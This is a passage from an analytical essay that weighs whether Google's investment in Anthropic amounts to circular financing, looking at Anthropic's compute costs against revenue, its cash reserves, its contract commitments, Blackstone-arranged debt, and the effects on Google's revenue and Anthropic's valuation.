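But Anthropic now earns more from its customers than it spends on computing. In the first nine months of 2026, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent about $19 billion on compute and infrastructure. The spending estimate adds 55% of first-half revenue, a share that Zinner takes from the prospectus, to Sean's figure of $9.9 billion for the third quarter. The charge would have been much more accurate a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so at least half of that spending had to be funded by investors or lenders.

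The revenue figure needs some adjustment. Anthropic counts the full price of Claude sales made through cloud marketplaces, including the fee the cloud provider keeps, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Those fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Google also buys Claude for its own use. Even so, first-half revenue of $16.3 billion exceeded computing costs by about $7 billion, enough to cover several billion dollars in fees.

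Anthropic also still has most of the money investors gave it. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. If Anthropic has spent so little of its investors' money, it can't have paid much of Google's investment back to Google.

This could change soon. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months after September, probably nearly all of it for computing. At the third-quarter pace, its revenue over the same period would be $68 billion, and it also has to pay salaries and other costs. Unless sales keep growing, it will have to use its savings. Google's $30 billion is about 12% of the roughly $249 billion Anthropic had after the IPO, so Google would be paying for a modest part of these costs.

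These sums also leave out Google's guarantees of lease payments on other companies' data centres, which help it sell its TPU chips. Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, reports that Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of these payments if the tenants default, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier. The guarantees cost Google nothing unless a tenant stops paying, and some may not concern Anthropic.

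In August, the investment firm Blackstone was sounding out investors about at least $36 billion of debt to pay for Anthropic's rental of Google chips, according to *黑石拟牵头360亿美元融资，Anthropic与谷歌的资金闭环再扩一环*, a Chinese article by 鲍 based on Bloomberg's reporting. The analyst Ed Elson, quoted in the article, saw this as an extension of the circle, because Google's billions weren't enough to rent Google's chips and Anthropic was borrowing more. But the loans also mean that lenders, as well as Google, are paying for the chips and taking some of the risk.

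#### Does it inflate Google's revenue?

Anthropic's payments raise Google's revenue, and the minimum is worth about 4% of Alphabet's revenue a year. That is noticeable but not enough to transform the company's results. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have bought the capacity without Google's investment.

Anthropic probably would have bought much of this computing without Google's investment. It has signed about $895 billion of commitments, and its minimum commitment to Google is less than 14% of that total. It also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, which was not among the seven suppliers that bought shares at the IPO. Either side can end that arrangement from early 2027. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026), a case study from the research group Epoch AI, also concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's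 expansion. Google's money may still have persuaded Anthropic to choose Google over another supplier, which would give Google an advantage over its competitors, but the demand for computing would be real.

#### Does it prop up Anthropic's valuation?

Judging by prices, the claim that Google pushed up Anthropic's valuation is the weakest part of the charge. Google paid February's price for its first $10 billion of shares when other investors were reportedly offering more than twice as much. An investor trying to push up the valuation is unlikely to have asked for the old price. At the IPO, buyers in the public offering paid $93.5 billion for shares at $83. Google's $10 billion was about 8% of the total raised, and all seven suppliers together contributed about 22%.

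Baker's point about confidence is harder to dismiss. Investors may have paid more for Anthropic because Google's backing made it look safer and gave it access to chips. Nobody can measure this effect, since there is no Anthropic without Google to compare it with. Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake, according to Lichtenberg, but it can't spend that gain unless it sells shares.

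### Whether the investment depends on cloud purchases

No published term requires Anthropic to buy from Google Cloud to receive Google's money. Google's conditions concern revenue and third-party compute agreements. Amazon's agreement does link its funding to cloud purchases, through capacity milestones.

The cloud contract doesn't appear to depend on the investment either. Anthropic can end it only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, so Anthropic would still owe the minimum even if it received no more of the conditional funding.

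The condition could still help Google sell TPUs indirectly, since the third-party agreements might cover Google's chips in data centres that other companies run. Rijo found large parts of the commercial agreements blacked out, and those parts could contain a link to particular purchases. The two companies also signed the financing agreement and the cloud contract in the same month, March 2026, so they very likely negotiated them together, even if neither contract formally depends on the other.
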